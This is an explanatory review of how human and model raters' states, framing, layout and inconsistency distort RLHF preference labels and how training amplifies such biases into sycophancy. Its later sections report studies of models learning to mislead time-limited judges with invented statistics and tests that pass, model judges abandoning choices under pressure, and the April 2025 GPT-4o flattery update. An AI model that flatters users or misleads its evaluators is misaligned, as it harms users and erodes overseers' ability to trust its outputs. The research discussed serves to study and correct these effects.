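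Tversky and Kahneman argued that people see outcomes as gains or losses relative to a starting point. People avoid risk when they can secure a gain but accept it to escape a loss.

The effect replicates well, though at a smaller size. In 2014 the Many Labs project repeated the problem with more than 6,000 people in 36 samples and found a difference of about 0.60 standard deviations, roughly half the original. A difference of that size would result if about 63% of people took the certain option with one wording and 37% with the other.

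Some researchers doubt that the two descriptions mean the same thing. "200 people will be saved" leaves out the other 400, so a reader could take it to mean at least 200. This can't be the whole explanation, because DeKay (2026), in *Risky-choice framing effects persist when option descriptions are matched and complete*, still found the framing effect when the descriptions were complete.

The choice of words can also convey information. *From preference shifts to information leaks* (Ghasemi, Harris and Newell, 2025) discusses this "information leakage" account, in which reacting to a frame can be rational. A surgeon who mentions a 90% chance of success rather than a 10% chance of failure may be hinting that the operation is a good idea. In rating work, the wording of a question could create a demand effect in the same way.

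Framing also affects opinions on public issues. In *Real, but Limited*, Amsalem and Zoizner combined 138 experiments on politics and concluded that framing does have an effect, but a limited one.

### Which reasons come to mind first

Query theory (2007) is one explanation of how wording changes a choice. According to the theory, people answer a question by asking themselves smaller ones in turn, such as "Why take the sure option?" and "Why gamble?" The wording of the problem affects which one they ask first, and they think of more reasons in answer to that one because recalling those reasons makes the others harder to recall.

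*A meta-analysis of query theory, a psychological process account of framing effects* (Composto, Duncan and colleagues, 2025) combined results from 27 papers on choices about risk, waiting for rewards, and options with several features. Changing how a choice was framed shifted the order in which people thought of reasons by 0.34 standard deviations. The order and content of those reasons statistically accounted for part of the frame's effect on choices.

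That result alone doesn't show that the order of reasons matters, since people might decide first and then think of reasons to match. Stronger evidence comes from experiments in which the researchers changed the order themselves, which cut the framing effect from 0.92 to 0.39 standard deviations. The remaining effect may have another cause, or the researchers may not have fully controlled which reasons people thought of first. Asking for reasons to gamble before reasons not to might also create a demand effect, which would exaggerate the role of recall.

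Query theory resembles the attention account of framing under deadlines, except that people search their memories rather than a screen. If it applies to rating work, asking raters for each reply's strengths before its faults might favour the warm reply.

### How the screen changes the labels

Kern, Eckman and colleagues (2023), in *Annotation Sensitivity*, tested how layout affects labels. They asked 917 online workers in the United States whether tweets contained offensive language, hate speech, both or neither. Everyone used the same definitions and the same pool of 3,000 tweets, but the researchers randomly assigned each worker to one of five designs.

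| Design | Labelled offensive | Labelled hate speech |
|---|---|---|
| Both questions on one screen | 51.6% | 26.8% |
| Two screens per tweet, hate speech first | 58.8% | 29.6% |
| Two screens per tweet, offensive language first | 58.5% | 28.2% |
| All tweets for hate speech, then all for offensive language | 54.4% | 33.5% |
| All tweets for offensive language, then all for hate speech | 59.0% | 31.8% |

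The single screen produced the fewest labels of both kinds. Kern and colleagues suspect it is the most common design in practice because it needs the fewest clicks. The low rates may come from satisficing, since a worker can tick one box and move on. When workers went through all their tweets twice, they applied each label less often if it came in the second round. Kern and colleagues suggest that tiredness may have lowered the quality of the later labels.

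They then trained BERT, a small language model often used for sorting text, on the labels from each design. Models trained on the single-screen labels were the least accurate at detecting offensive language, at 77.2% compared with 79.2% to 80.2% for the others. This measure gives equal weight to tweets with and without the label. But the test combined labels from all five designs, which put a model trained on the most unusual set at a disadvantage. The lower score doesn't show that the single-screen labels were worse, and there is no answer key for hate speech to check them against.

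Models trained on hate speech labels from the last design in the table needed more examples to reach acceptable accuracy, although the researchers trained only one model for each amount of data. Models did no better on test labels from the design they were trained on than on labels from the others, so each design's effect was more complicated than a pattern that a model could learn and reproduce.

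### Whether model annotators share the problem

Layout still affects the answers when language models replace the workers. Reiter, Kern and colleagues (*Reliable but Design-Sensitive*, 2026) gave the same 3,000 tweets to seven models under 12 designs. They asked the two questions together or separately, showed one tweet or six at a time, and did or didn't request a confidence score. A model's agreement with its own earlier labels was typically 0.91 when the design stayed the same but only 0.76 when it changed, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Testing a model by repeating the same prompt would therefore miss much of this inconsistency.

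The models were somewhat more sensitive to design than people were. The share of tweets that a model labelled offensive had a standard deviation of 4.6 percentage points across the six designs without confidence scores, compared with 3.3 points across the five human designs. For hate speech, the standard deviations were 5.1 and 2.7 points. The comparison is rough because the human and model designs weren't identical.

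Developers also can't test a layout on people and assume that models will react the same way. Asking both questions together lowered the share of tweets that people labelled offensive by 6.0 points but raised the models' share by 2.7 points. Showing six tweets at once raised the rate of hate speech labels for three models and lowered it for four.

Models can also be sensitive to whether an option is framed positively or negatively. *Evaluating Stochastic Collapse and Implicit Bias in Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) includes a choice between an option that mentions a "10% failure rate" and one framed positively. Nearly all the models tested overwhelmingly chose the positive one.

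### When one person gives two scores

Kern and colleagues had different people use different screens in their experiment, whereas Ghafouri and colleagues used two public datasets to look for inconsistency within individuals. In the first, *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues, 2024), about 1,400 people chatted with language models and scored the replies on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect", recorded as 1 to 100. In the second, *PluriHarms* (Li, Mire and colleagues, 2026), 100 people rated how harmful 150 requests to an AI were, from 0 to 100.

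Ghafouri and colleagues looked for pairs of similar items scored by the same person, and counted a pair as inconsistent if the scores differed by 15 points or more. By this measure, 136 of 683 pairs in PRISM (20%) and 240 of 673 in PluriHarms (36%) were inconsistent. In their appendix, they report a higher rate for PRISM, 55% of 43,933 pairs at the same similarity threshold, but don't explain the difference. The larger set may include different replies to the same prompt, which people have good reason to score differently.

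The PluriHarms figure has a similar problem. All 673 observations come from seven pairs of requests, and Ghafouri and colleagues judged that four of these pairs deserved different scores, for example because one request described cruelty more graphically. Their breakdown implies that about 106 of the 240 gaps came from people who correctly scored the worse request clearly higher.

The remaining three pairs are a better test, because Ghafouri and colleagues considered both versions of the request equivalent.

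| Subject of the request | Average score, first version | Average score, second version | Raters with a gap above 30 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Education of Goldman Sachs executives | 6.2 | 6.2 | 5.0% |
| Finding weaknesses in an app | 48.2 | 49.3 | 22.2% |
| Overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems | 79.6 | 64.7 | 24.2% |

One rater gave the two versions of the reactor request scores of 100 and 0. The average also fell by 15 points between the versions, so the wording seems to have caused a systematic error. But the versions may not be perfectly equivalent, since one mentions ignoring alarms and the other mentions maximising power output, which could sound more like ordinary engineering.

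The app requests produced almost as many large gaps, but the averages hardly differed, so upward and downward shifts cancelled out. This looks more like individual inconsistency than a shared reaction to wording. Nobody rated an identical request twice, so it is unknown how many of these gaps would have appeared without rewording. Ghafouri and colleagues also surveyed 15 people on two reworded pairs and found a clear shift for only one pair.

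### The 44 repeated cases

PRISM allows a stricter test, because some people scored the same reply from the same model to the same prompt more than once. Ghafouri and colleagues found 44 cases in which these scores differed by at least 15 points, with an average gap of 35 points.

They classified 25 of the cases as non-attitudes, including the exchange of greetings that one person scored three very different ways. Another 14 were constructed preferences. For example, someone gave 87 and 54 to a neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model, perhaps because it seemed balanced at one moment and evasive at another. Four cases looked like measurement errors, such as a score of 47 for a reply that only repeated the prompt, when the same person elsewhere gave that reply a 1. The last case, a reply that agreed with a political statement, seemed to involve a real but unsettled preference.

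Little can be inferred from these proportions about labels in general, because Ghafouri and colleagues chose the cases for their widely differing scores. They acknowledge that they can't estimate how common non-attitudes are among consistent answers. If 57% of inconsistent scores come from non-attitudes, the share among all scores could be tiny.

The classification also depends heavily on judgments about content. Ghafouri and colleagues asked whether anyone could plausibly have a stable preference about each exchange, and decided that greetings and thanks gave no basis for one. They then found that all 18 cases with such content were non-attitudes, which follows almost directly from their sorting method. A rater who moved the slider carelessly could also produce the same ratings as one who had no stable preference.

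The 44 cases may also not all be changes of mind over time. After the first exchange in a PRISM conversation, Kirk and colleagues showed people two replies from the same model together. A short prompt can easily get the same reply twice, so many of the repeated scores probably come from identical replies shown side by side. A person who saw no difference might still have moved the sliders apart to pick a winner. The three scores for the one greeting must have come from more than one screen, since each screen showed at most two replies from the same model.

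The sliders showed no numbers, so small gaps between scores were to be expected. Kirk and colleagues recommend treating scores within 5 to 10 points of each other as ties, partly because of how people scored duplicate replies. An average gap of 35 points is too large to explain this way, but these cases are better evidence of careless or arbitrary scoring than of preferences that changed from one day to the next.

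### How many majority labels flipped

Ghafouri and colleagues also reported that filtering out inconsistent raters flipped the majority harm label for 18.6% of the PluriHarms requests. They measured inconsistency for this analysis in another way, by grouping the requests into themes such as privacy or self-harm and calculating

inconsistency ratio = variance of a rater's scores within a theme / variance expected in a random set of that rater's scores

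A ratio near 1 means that a rater's scores for one theme vary as much as scores picked at random. Raters with ratios below the median gave harm scores 13.2 points higher on average than those above it. Ghafouri and colleagues concluded that inconsistent raters are more permissive, so their errors bias the labels toward lower harm scores.

But this ratio is based on different requests about the same theme, not repeated or reworded ones. Li and colleagues chose requests that ranged from harmless to severe, so an attentive rater should score them differently. A high ratio may partly reflect a rater noticing those differences.

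The scale's upper limit could also make strict raters look consistent. Suppose two raters rank the requests' harmfulness in the same order, but the strict one scores each request 40 points higher, up to the limit of 100. The lenient rater gives four requests on a serious theme 40, 60, 80 and 100, and four milder requests 0, 0, 20 and 20. The strict rater gives the serious requests 80, 100, 100 and 100, and the milder ones 40, 40, 60 and 60. For the serious theme, the lenient rater's ratio is about 0.49 and the strict rater's about 0.15. Both raters are equally consistent, but the strict one's ratio is lower because the scale stops at 100.

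Dividing by each rater's own overall variance corrects for people who use a narrow part of the scale everywhere, but not for people who reach the end of the scale only on certain themes. Ghafouri and colleagues found a strong correlation (−0.65) between the ratio and average harm scores, some of which could have arisen this way. Asking raters to score identical requests twice would be a fairer test if the comparison included only requests that both strict and lenient raters placed near the middle of the scale.

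The 18.6% figure seems to combine two separate results. Ghafouri and colleagues obtained majority labels by repeatedly sampling five raters and treating scores above 50 as harmful. Using only the more consistent half of the raters flipped 17 of the 150 labels (11.3%), and using only the less consistent half flipped 11. Together these make 28 of 150, or 18.7%, but a developer who filtered out inconsistent raters would see only the 17 flips.

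Even 17 flips may overstate the effect in ordinary datasets. Li and colleagues aimed for 64% of the requests to fall near the middle of the harm scale, where a small shift can change the majority. Some labels would probably also flip if a developer kept a random half of the raters, so a fair estimate would subtract those flips. The result does establish that the choice of raters can determine borderline labels. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether filtering would produce a better reward model.

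### Failing to notice a swapped choice

Choice blindness is the failure to notice that someone has replaced one's choice with another. In 2005, Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and colleagues asked people to choose between photographs of faces, then sometimes secretly handed them the photograph they had rejected. People noticed only 13% of the swaps at the time, and many gave reasons for choosing the face they had rejected.

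Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, tested whether people notice when their choice between two AI replies is swapped. Fifty online workers each compared 20 pairs and explained half of their choices on a separate page. For four of those explanations, the page showed the reply they had rejected as the one they had chosen. The workers pointed out only 18 of the 200 swaps, so 91% went undetected. Eleven workers objected to at least one swap, and nine others mentioned the swaps only in a questionnaire at the end.

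In 34.5% of the swapped cases, the worker's explanation matched the reply they had originally chosen, even though the other reply was on the screen. In another 21%, it described features of the displayed reply, and in 35.5% it was too vague to match either.

Workers who failed to notice a swap may still have had a real preference originally. The page displayed only one reply, without its A or B label, and by the end of the task each worker had read 40 unfamiliar replies. A worker could choose the more accurate reply for a good reason and forget a moment later which text it was. The explanations that matched the original choice suggest that many workers remembered something about their reasons. Some workers may also have noticed the swap, assumed it was a technical fault, and said nothing so they could finish the job.

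Weak preferences probably also played a part. The workers agreed with the dataset's existing labels only 56.1% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing, so many pairs may have been close. Earlier research cited by Wu found that people notice more swaps, between 33% and 50%, when the swapped answers concern their own moral views. Repeating some pairs without telling the workers would test more directly whether their preferences were stable.

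The 91% figure is also not an error rate for preference labels, because in ordinary rating work nobody secretly exchanges the replies and the recorded label is the original choice. Wu separately corrupted labels on purpose to test their effect on a reward model, but the human experiment doesn't show how often such corruption happens.

The experiment shows that a sensible explanation written after a choice is poor evidence that the recorded choice is right. If a software fault reversed some labels, raters reviewing their own work would probably miss most of the mistakes. The review could also change their preferences, because people in earlier experiments who accepted a swapped face tended to favour it in later choices.

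### Telling a model judge that it chose the other reply

Wu ran a similar test on fifteen language models acting as judges in place of human raters. Each model chose between two replies and gave its reasons. The experimenter then calmly congratulated it on preferring the reply it had rejected and asked for more detail. Nine models accepted this false statement at most 1.5% of the time, while the other six accepted it 4.1% to 33% of the time.

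This test is easier than the human one because a model can reread its earlier answer in the conversation. When Wu had the models give only a choice at first, without reasons, acceptance rose significantly for four of them. For DeepSeek-R1, it rose from 1.5% to 51.7%. Six others still corrected the mistake almost every time, so the need for written reasons varies by model.

Explicit pressure had a much larger effect. In this version the experimenter correctly stated which reply the model had chosen, but called the other one much better and suggested that the model reconsider. The thirteen models with usable results gave in at a median rate of 91.4%. The experimenter offered no argument or new information, so the models had little reason to treat the opinion as strong evidence. Most of these models abandoned their choice when the experimenter disagreed with it, even though they could correct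 a false account of what they had chosen.

The fifteen models date from 2024 and 2025, and newer ones may respond differently. The result also matters less when a model judges each pair in a fresh conversation, because nobody disagrees with it there. It matters more when the text under review contains an opinion, such as when a user tells a chatbot that its first answer was better than its second. A developer can't always remove such remarks, since they may be part of the conversation the model has to judge.

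## How distorted labels reach a trained model

Labels from the end of a bad shift go into the same dataset as labels from a quiet morning. If strained raters favour reply B, the warmer reply to the distressed woman, their bias can affect a chatbot only if the reward model learns it and the policy then learns it from the reward model. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk work out how that could happen, using made-up values for the size of the bias.

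### One lean, followed through training

Suppose raters in their normal state choose reply B half the time, so the probability p of preferring B is 0.50. In a strained state they choose it 65% of the time, a shift δ (delta) of 0.15. If a fraction f of the labels comes from strained raters, then

average preference for B = (1 − f) × p + f × (p + δ) = p + f × δ

If f is 0.20, the average is 0.50 + 0.20 × 0.15 = 0.53, so B gets about 5,300 votes in 10,000 labels instead of 5,000.

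This step assumes that a rater is either strained or not, and that every strained label shifts by the same amount, but some people might lean the other way. If half the strained labels moved 15 points towards B and half moved 15 points away, the average would stay at 50%. Neutral questions should show little shift, so the relevant f is the strained share of labels on prompts like the woman's. That share could be well above the share in the whole dataset if upsetting prompts arrive in blocks.

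The reward model comes next. Running the Bradley-Terry formula backwards turns a preference probability into a difference between scores:

score of B − score of A = ln(p / (1 − p))

At 0.50 the difference is 0, and at 0.53 it is about 0.12, a small advantage.

The figure of 0.12 applies only if the reward model fits this one pair perfectly. A real reward model uses the same parameters for every pair and scores replies that no rater has seen. It might not learn the bias if the strained labels are few and varied. Or it might learn to score reassuring phrases higher in general, even in a reply to someone who only wanted help with a resignation letter.

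The last step is the policy. With λ again the price of moving away from the reference model, the policy that training aims for has a simple form:

probability of a response ∝ reference probability × exp(score / λ)

An extra 0.12 in B's score therefore multiplies the odds of B over A by exp(0.12 / λ). With λ at 0.1, that is exp(1.2), or about 3.3. If the reference model wrote only A and B, each half the time, the trained policy would write B 77% of the time, turning a lean of 3 percentage points in the labels into one of 27 points in the output.

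The lean grows because training does not ask the policy to match the raters' proportions. It asks for high scores, and a small λ makes even a slight advantage worth pursuing. Different values give very different results:

| Strained share of labels | Shift in those labels | Average preference for B | Added score | Odds multiplied by (λ = 1) | Odds multiplied by (λ = 0.1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
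| 10% | 10 points | 51% | 0.04 | 1.04 | 1.5 |
| 20% | 15 points | 53% | 0.12 | 1.13 | 3.3 |
| 50% | 15 points | 57.5% | 0.30 | 1.35 | 21 |

Training exaggerates sound preferences in the same way, which gives some protection against distorted labels. Suppose rested raters would choose the plain reply A 60% of the time, and strain lowers this to 57%. With λ at 0.1, the strained labels would leave the policy favouring A by about 17 to 1 instead of 58 to 1, and A's share of the output would fall from 98% to 94%. The same shift distorts the output far more when the raters' ordinary preference is close to even.

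The 3.3 figure is not a forecast for any real chatbot. Actual training stops short of the perfect policy, and that policy also has to spread its probability over a huge number of responses. The value of λ means little without the scale of the scores, because doubling every score has the same effect as halving λ. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk add that later rounds of training with other raters could weaken the lean, as could a system prompt, the standing instructions a developer gives a chatbot.

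### What correlation between raters adds

Raters who work for the same vendor, on the same schedule and with the same material may become strained together. It is tempting to blame this correlation for the lean, but it appears nowhere in p + f × δ. A lean survives averaging even if every rater is strained independently of the others. What correlation does is reduce the amount of information in the labels. Survey statisticians measure the loss with the design effect:

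design effect = 1 + (n − 1) × ρ

effective number of raters = N / design effect

Here N raters work in groups of n, each rater gives one label, and ρ (rho) is the correlation between labels from the same group. ρ is 0 if group members judge independently and 1 if they always agree. With 1,000 raters in five groups of 200 and ρ at 0.1, the design effect is 1 + 199 × 0.1 = 20.9, so the 1,000 raters provide about as much information as 48 independent raters.

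For a pair on which people split evenly, the average of 1,000 independent labels has a standard error of 1.6 percentage points. With only 48 independent labels, the standard error is 7.2 points, so a lean of 3 points would be very hard to see. A single dataset could also miss the true average by 7 points just because two of the five groups had a bad month. Such errors cancel over many datasets, but a developer training a model usually has only one and can't tell from it whether a lean is lasting or came from a bad month.

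Hiring more people into the same groups hardly helps. Doubling each group to 400 raises the effective number from 48 to 49, while adding five new groups of 200 raises it to 96. This holds only if the new groups work under different conditions.

Nobody has measured ρ among people who label data for RLHF, and the 0.1 is an illustration. *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?* (2026) found that allowing for correlation between votes on the same prompt made almost no difference to the uncertainty in Arena's public preference votes (a median ratio of 1.000). This is weak evidence about a vendor's workforce, because very few of those votes share a prompt and Arena's visitors are not teams working the same shift.

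A panel of AI judges would not necessarily provide more independent opinions. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, applied the same formula to nine models from seven families, which judged whether one sentence followed from another. On the main dataset of 1,000 items, the average correlation between two models' errors was 0.39, so the nine votes were equivalent to 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.39), or about 2.2, independent votes. The majority was right 72.0% of the time and the best single model 71.8%. Even when all nine agreed, they were wrong on 9% of the items. Human annotators did better, with the equivalent of 4.0 to 5.8 independent votes across three datasets, but their errors still overlapped considerably. These figures don't measure how much a common mood or workload contributes, because people can also share errors when an item is confusing.

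### A hypothesis and a plan for an audit

Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk offer a hypothesis and a way to test it. They have not measured a shift in real preference data, and they assumed the values of f, δ and ρ. The evidence on raters' working conditions makes a shift plausible but does not show that one has occurred.

Their audit would test finished models on 200 prompts, 50 each on trauma, loneliness, neutral questions and borderline safety cases, and collect at least five responses to each prompt. Software would then measure features such as how early a response validates the user's feelings and how many sentences offer validation compared with practical help. If strained raters shaped the model, these features should be strongest in responses about trauma and loneliness and close to normal in responses to neutral questions. Slightly more warmth across all prompts would be consistent with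 an ordinary preference for a friendly tone.

The planned pilot only tests whether the measurements work, because a developer may have wanted extra warmth for people in distress. It compares three stages of Tulu 3, an openly released model whose newer preference labels came from OpenAI's GPT-4o. The pilot could therefore detect a habit that passed from GPT-4o to Tulu 3 without any human rater taking part at that stage.

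One of the predictions is that the longer raters are exposed to disturbing material, the more they prefer unconditional validation. Only companies that hold raters' records can test this.

### Wu's corrupted labels

Developers usually test a reward model on comparisons held out of training, and count how often it gives the higher score to the reply raters chose. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk point out that if the same strained raters labelled the test comparisons, a reward model that has learned their bias will still do well. Wu's experiment shows that the test is also insensitive to plain errors.

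Wu reversed a random share of the labels in HH-RLHF, a public Anthropic dataset with 160,800 training comparisons. Wu then trained two reward models, DeBERTa with 86 million parameters (adjustable numbers) and Gemma-2-2B with about 2 billion, and tested them on 8,552 comparisons with the original labels. Accuracy fell by only 0.9 percentage points when 10% of the labels were reversed, 2.5 points at 20% and 4.5 points at 30%. The reward signal, the average difference between the scores of chosen and rejected replies, shrank much faster. It halved when 16.3% of the labels were reversed for DeBERTa and 32.6% for Gemma.

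The Bradley-Terry formula explains most of this contrast. If raters choose one reply over another 90% of the time, the difference between the two scores is 2.2. Reversing 20% of the labels at random lowers the 90% to 74% (0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2) and the score difference to about 1.0. The better reply still has the higher score, and accuracy depends only on which score is higher.

If every difference shrank by exactly half, a developer could correct for the halved signal by halving λ and get the same policy as before. But the corruption also changed which reply scored higher in some pairs. With 10% of labels reversed, DeBERTa disagreed with its uncorrupted version on 11% of the test pairs, and with 30% reversed, it disagreed on 20%. Any two training runs would normally disagree on some pairs.

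Errors on close pairs did the most damage. In a separate test, Wu reversed the 30% of labels with the smallest score differences, which nearly destroyed the signal in both reward models. Reversing the 30% with the largest differences left it mostly intact. DeBERTa's disagreement with its uncorrupted version was 40% in the first case and 23% in the second. This is a concern for state effects because a mood or a deadline can most easily change a choice that was nearly even. Wu's test was much harsher, though, since it reversed every label in the targeted group, while the strained raters in the earlier example only moved an even split to 53%.

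Wu also tested whether corrupted reward models pick worse replies. For each of 200 prompts, a language model wrote 64 replies, each reward model picked the one it scored highest, and the uncorrupted reward model scored that pick. Training on clean labels raised this score by 0.335 compared with picking a reply at random. Reversing half the labels necessarily removed the gain, because such labels contain no information about preference. Even so, the reward model trained on them gave its own picks steadily higher scores as the number of replies increased, so a developer watching those scores would have seen apparent improvement. Wu did not train a policy with reinforcement learning, so the damage to a finished chatbot is an extrapolation.

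The strained labels in the earlier example push an even split towards B, whereas reversing 20% of the labels at random would leave it even. Wu's thresholds of 16% and 33% apply to random reversals, so they are not safe limits for fatigue or distress, where a consistent lean starts to move the scores at any size. They do show how little an accuracy test can reveal. Wu mentions a scoring bug in UltraFeedback, a widely used dataset, that changed the preferred reply in nearly half the examples. People found it by reading the data, months after the dataset's release.

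### How a small bias becomes more flattery

The best-studied bias in preference data favours sycophancy, the tendency to affirm what a user believes even when it is wrong. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, proved when training makes such a trait more common. For the same idealised policy as before,

change in the trait's frequency = Cov(trait, exp(score / λ)) / Z

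The covariance is taken over the reference model's responses, and it is positive when responses with the trait tend to have larger values of exp(score / λ). Z is the average of exp(score / λ) over the same responses. When λ is large, the rule reduces to a comparison of average scores, so flattery becomes more common if flattering responses score higher on average than responses that correct the user.

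When λ is small, a few high-scoring responses can affect training more than the average score does. Suppose half of the reference model's responses correct the user and score 0.1 each. The other half agree with the user, and 99% of these score 0 while 1% score 1, for an average of 0.01. With λ at 1, training lowers the share of agreeing responses from 50% to 48%. With λ at 0.1, it raises the share to 99%, because the rare responses that score 1 become much more likely. A developer who compared only average scores would expect flattery to fall in both cases.

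The effect of distorted labels also depends on how the reference model already behaves. If flattering responses have a steady advantage of 0.12 and λ is 0.1, a model that flatters half the time will do so 77% of the time after training, while one that flatters 1% of the time will rise only to about 3%. A few labels given under strain would therefore do less harm to a model that already handles distressed users well.

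Shapira and colleagues trace the score advantage to comparisons between an agreeing response and a correcting one. The advantage depends on the average log-odds, ln(p / (1 − p)), where p is the probability that raters choose the agreeing response, so strong preferences carry extra weight. If raters chose the agreeing response 55% of the time in nine such pairs but only 5% of the time in a tenth, the average would be negative and the reward model would favour correction overall.

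They then tested public reward models on factual questions in which the user suggested a wrong answer or challenged a right one. For each question, they had a model write 64 responses that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the mistake. On roughly 30% to 40% of the questions, the reward models gave the agreeing responses a higher average score. When the researchers had a reward model pick the best of several responses, flattery increased on those questions and decreased on the others, as the theory predicts. The model that wrote the responses was told whether to agree or disagree, so the share of affected questions could differ for responses written without such instructions.

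These experiments don't show why the raters favoured agreement. Shapira and colleagues suggest that a rater may prefer whatever feels supportive, or may share the user's mistake. They conjecture that if the second explanation matters much, bias should be worst when the person who wrote the prompt also rates the answer. Neither explanation involves the rater's state, and they did not vary it. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk borrow the mechanism and propose strain as another possible source of the initial bias.

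Shapira and colleagues also derive the smallest penalty on agreement that would stop training from making a model agree more. In the example with a steady advantage, the penalty is 0.12, which cancels the advantage. They haven't trained a model with this penalty. Using it requires software that reliably detects agreement, and a developer worried about strained raters would first have to know which trait the strain favours.

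### Convincing people who have three minutes

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) trained small models to answer questions about long passages and to write programs. Human judges had three minutes to decide whether each answer was correct and ten minutes for each program. Training led the judges to approve more outputs, including more of the wrong ones, but barely improved correctness.

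| Task and source of reward | Rise in approval | Wrong outputs accepted before training | Wrong outputs accepted after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, reward model made for the task | 6.0 points | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Questions, reward model made from Arena votes | 9.4 points | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programs, reward for passing the two simplest tests | 14.3 points | 29.6% | 47.9% |

The trained models cited invented statistics and argued more consistently for wrong answers. Their programs were harder to read and often passed the few tests the judges wrote. The judges spent slightly longer on programs and wrote slightly more tests than before, so they weren't putting in less effort.

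The time limits applied only to the people who judged the finished models. The task-specific reward model learned from people who had no time limit, and the programming reward used no labels. The experiment therefore tests how training a model affects hurried people's judgments of it, and does not test the effect of training on hurried labels.

The question-answering result is now in doubt. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, inspected the code and found that the reward model never received the passage. The policy received only the beginning, which left out information needed for the answer in about 86% to 88% of cases. Without that information, a policy can't learn to answer correctly, though it can still learn to sound convincing.

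Chandna and colleagues repeated the training with Arena votes, using the full passages and a newer model that could reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%. In the original setup, the reward had gone up while accuracy slipped, but this did not happen in the new run. It also did not happen when they shortened the passages again and kept the newer model, so the missing text may not be the whole explanation, although accuracy in that run was close to guessing. They reran only one of the three setups and did not repeat the human part. The programming result still stands, although the training software also cut off about a third of the problem descriptions.

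A narrower claim survives, which is that training favours persuasion when rewards are assigned without any means of checking the truth. Wen and colleagues seem to have created that situation by accident in the question task. It arises naturally when a rater compares two replies to a stranger in distress, because the rater has no passage to consult.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

The clearest case from a commercial product involved user ratings. On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. The new version flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI changed the system prompt on the night of Sunday 27 April and began restoring the old version the next day.

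According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company had added a reward signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons that users can click beside a response. It had also made other changes, including to how it used memory and fresher data. Each change had looked good by itself, but OpenAI believed that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery. In its earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company blamed too much focus on short-term feedback and promised to give more weight to users' long-term satisfaction.

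A user who clicks thumbs-up on a reply has usually just read it and doesn't yet know how its advice will turn out. Someone who asks whether to send an angry message may still be angry when rating the answer. The person rating the reply also wrote the prompt, and Shapira and colleagues suspect that this arrangement produces the most flattery.

OpenAI's checks before release failed. Its automated tests looked good, and the small group of users who tried the new version liked it. The user trial relied partly on thumbs-up ratings and side-by-side preferences, so it shared the weakness of the new reward signal. Some expert testers felt the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no test for flattery at that stage and released the model because the trial users liked it.

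This is good evidence that a bias in immediate ratings can reach a product used by hundreds of millions of people, but weaker evidence of how much the bias contributed. OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment and did not report results from training the model without the thumbs data. It also did not examine the mood of the people who clicked. Users may like flattery just as much when they are calm, in which case their mood had little to do with the bias.

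### The links that nobody has measured

The evidence covers different parts of the path from a rater's state to a model's behaviour. Ghafouri and colleagues found inconsistent ratings in real datasets but didn't connect them to rater state or train a model on them. Wu trained reward models on computer-generated errors. Shapira and colleagues started with reward models whose raters had worked under unknown conditions. OpenAI saw a change in a finished model's behaviour but couldn't isolate the cause.

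Kern and colleagues' experiment came closest to connecting the first steps in this process, but it varied the screen layout, not the workers' state, and its models labelled tweets.

A similar experiment could test the effect of a deadline. A developer would randomly assign raters to have either one minute per comparison or as long as they liked. Both groups would judge the same pairs, and the developer would train a separate reward model and policy on each group's labels. Each set of labels would need several training runs, because even two runs on identical labels produce somewhat different models.

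The first link would be the easiest to measure. In ordinary data, a 15-point shift in a fifth of the labels produces an overall difference of 3 points, and an 80% chance of detecting it requires about 4,400 independent labels in each of two groups. If every rater in one group works under the deadline, the full 15 points should be visible, and about 170 labels per group would be enough. Both designs would need more labels if raters' judgments were correlated. Distress is harder to study this way. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk warn that inducing it could retraumatise people, so such experiments would need ethical review.

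## Which judgment should count when a person disagrees with themselves

Training separate models on hurried and unhurried labels would show how much a deadline matters, but not which model is better. Calling the hurried labels distorted assumes that the unhurried ones are closer to the truth, or to what the rater really wants. That assumption is easy to defend when a hurried rater overlooks an incorrect date, but harder when someone wants one thing tonight and another tomorrow without being wrong about the facts either time.

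Suppose a man learns that an old friend has mocked him in a group chat, and angrily tells an AI assistant to send a message ending the friendship. The assistant sends it, and by morning he wishes it hadn't. Most people would probably side with his calmer judgment.

Childbirth is a harder case. *Discount Functions and the Measurement of Patients' Values* (Christensen-Szalanski, 1984) found that women preferred to avoid anaesthesia when asked roughly a month before the birth and again in early labour, but cared more about avoiding pain once labour was fully under way. A month after the birth, their preferences had moved back towards avoiding anaesthesia. The calm judgments agree with each other, but the women made them when they weren't in severe pain.

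### What a calm, informed person would want

The economist John Harsanyi argued in 1977 that people's true preferences are the ones they would have if they knew all the relevant facts, reasoned carefully and were in a good state of mind for choosing. In 1979 the philosopher Richard Brandt similarly proposed testing whether a desire would survive repeated, vivid reflection on the facts. Peter Railton added in 1986 that an informed version of a person should choose for the person as they actually are. For example, a chess master might enjoy difficult games but still want their beginner self to start with easy ones.

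Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein use a related standard to defend "nudges", which steer people's choices by changing how options are presented. According to *Preference purification and the inner rational agent* (Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden, 2016), Thaler and Sunstein count a decision as bad if people would not have made it with full attention, complete information, unlimited cognitive ability and complete self-control.

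This standard usually favours the man's calm judgment, because when he is calm he can remember both the insult and the ten good years before it. But if the friend has belittled him for years and he usually makes excuses for it, his anger may have made him notice something important that he overlooks when calm.

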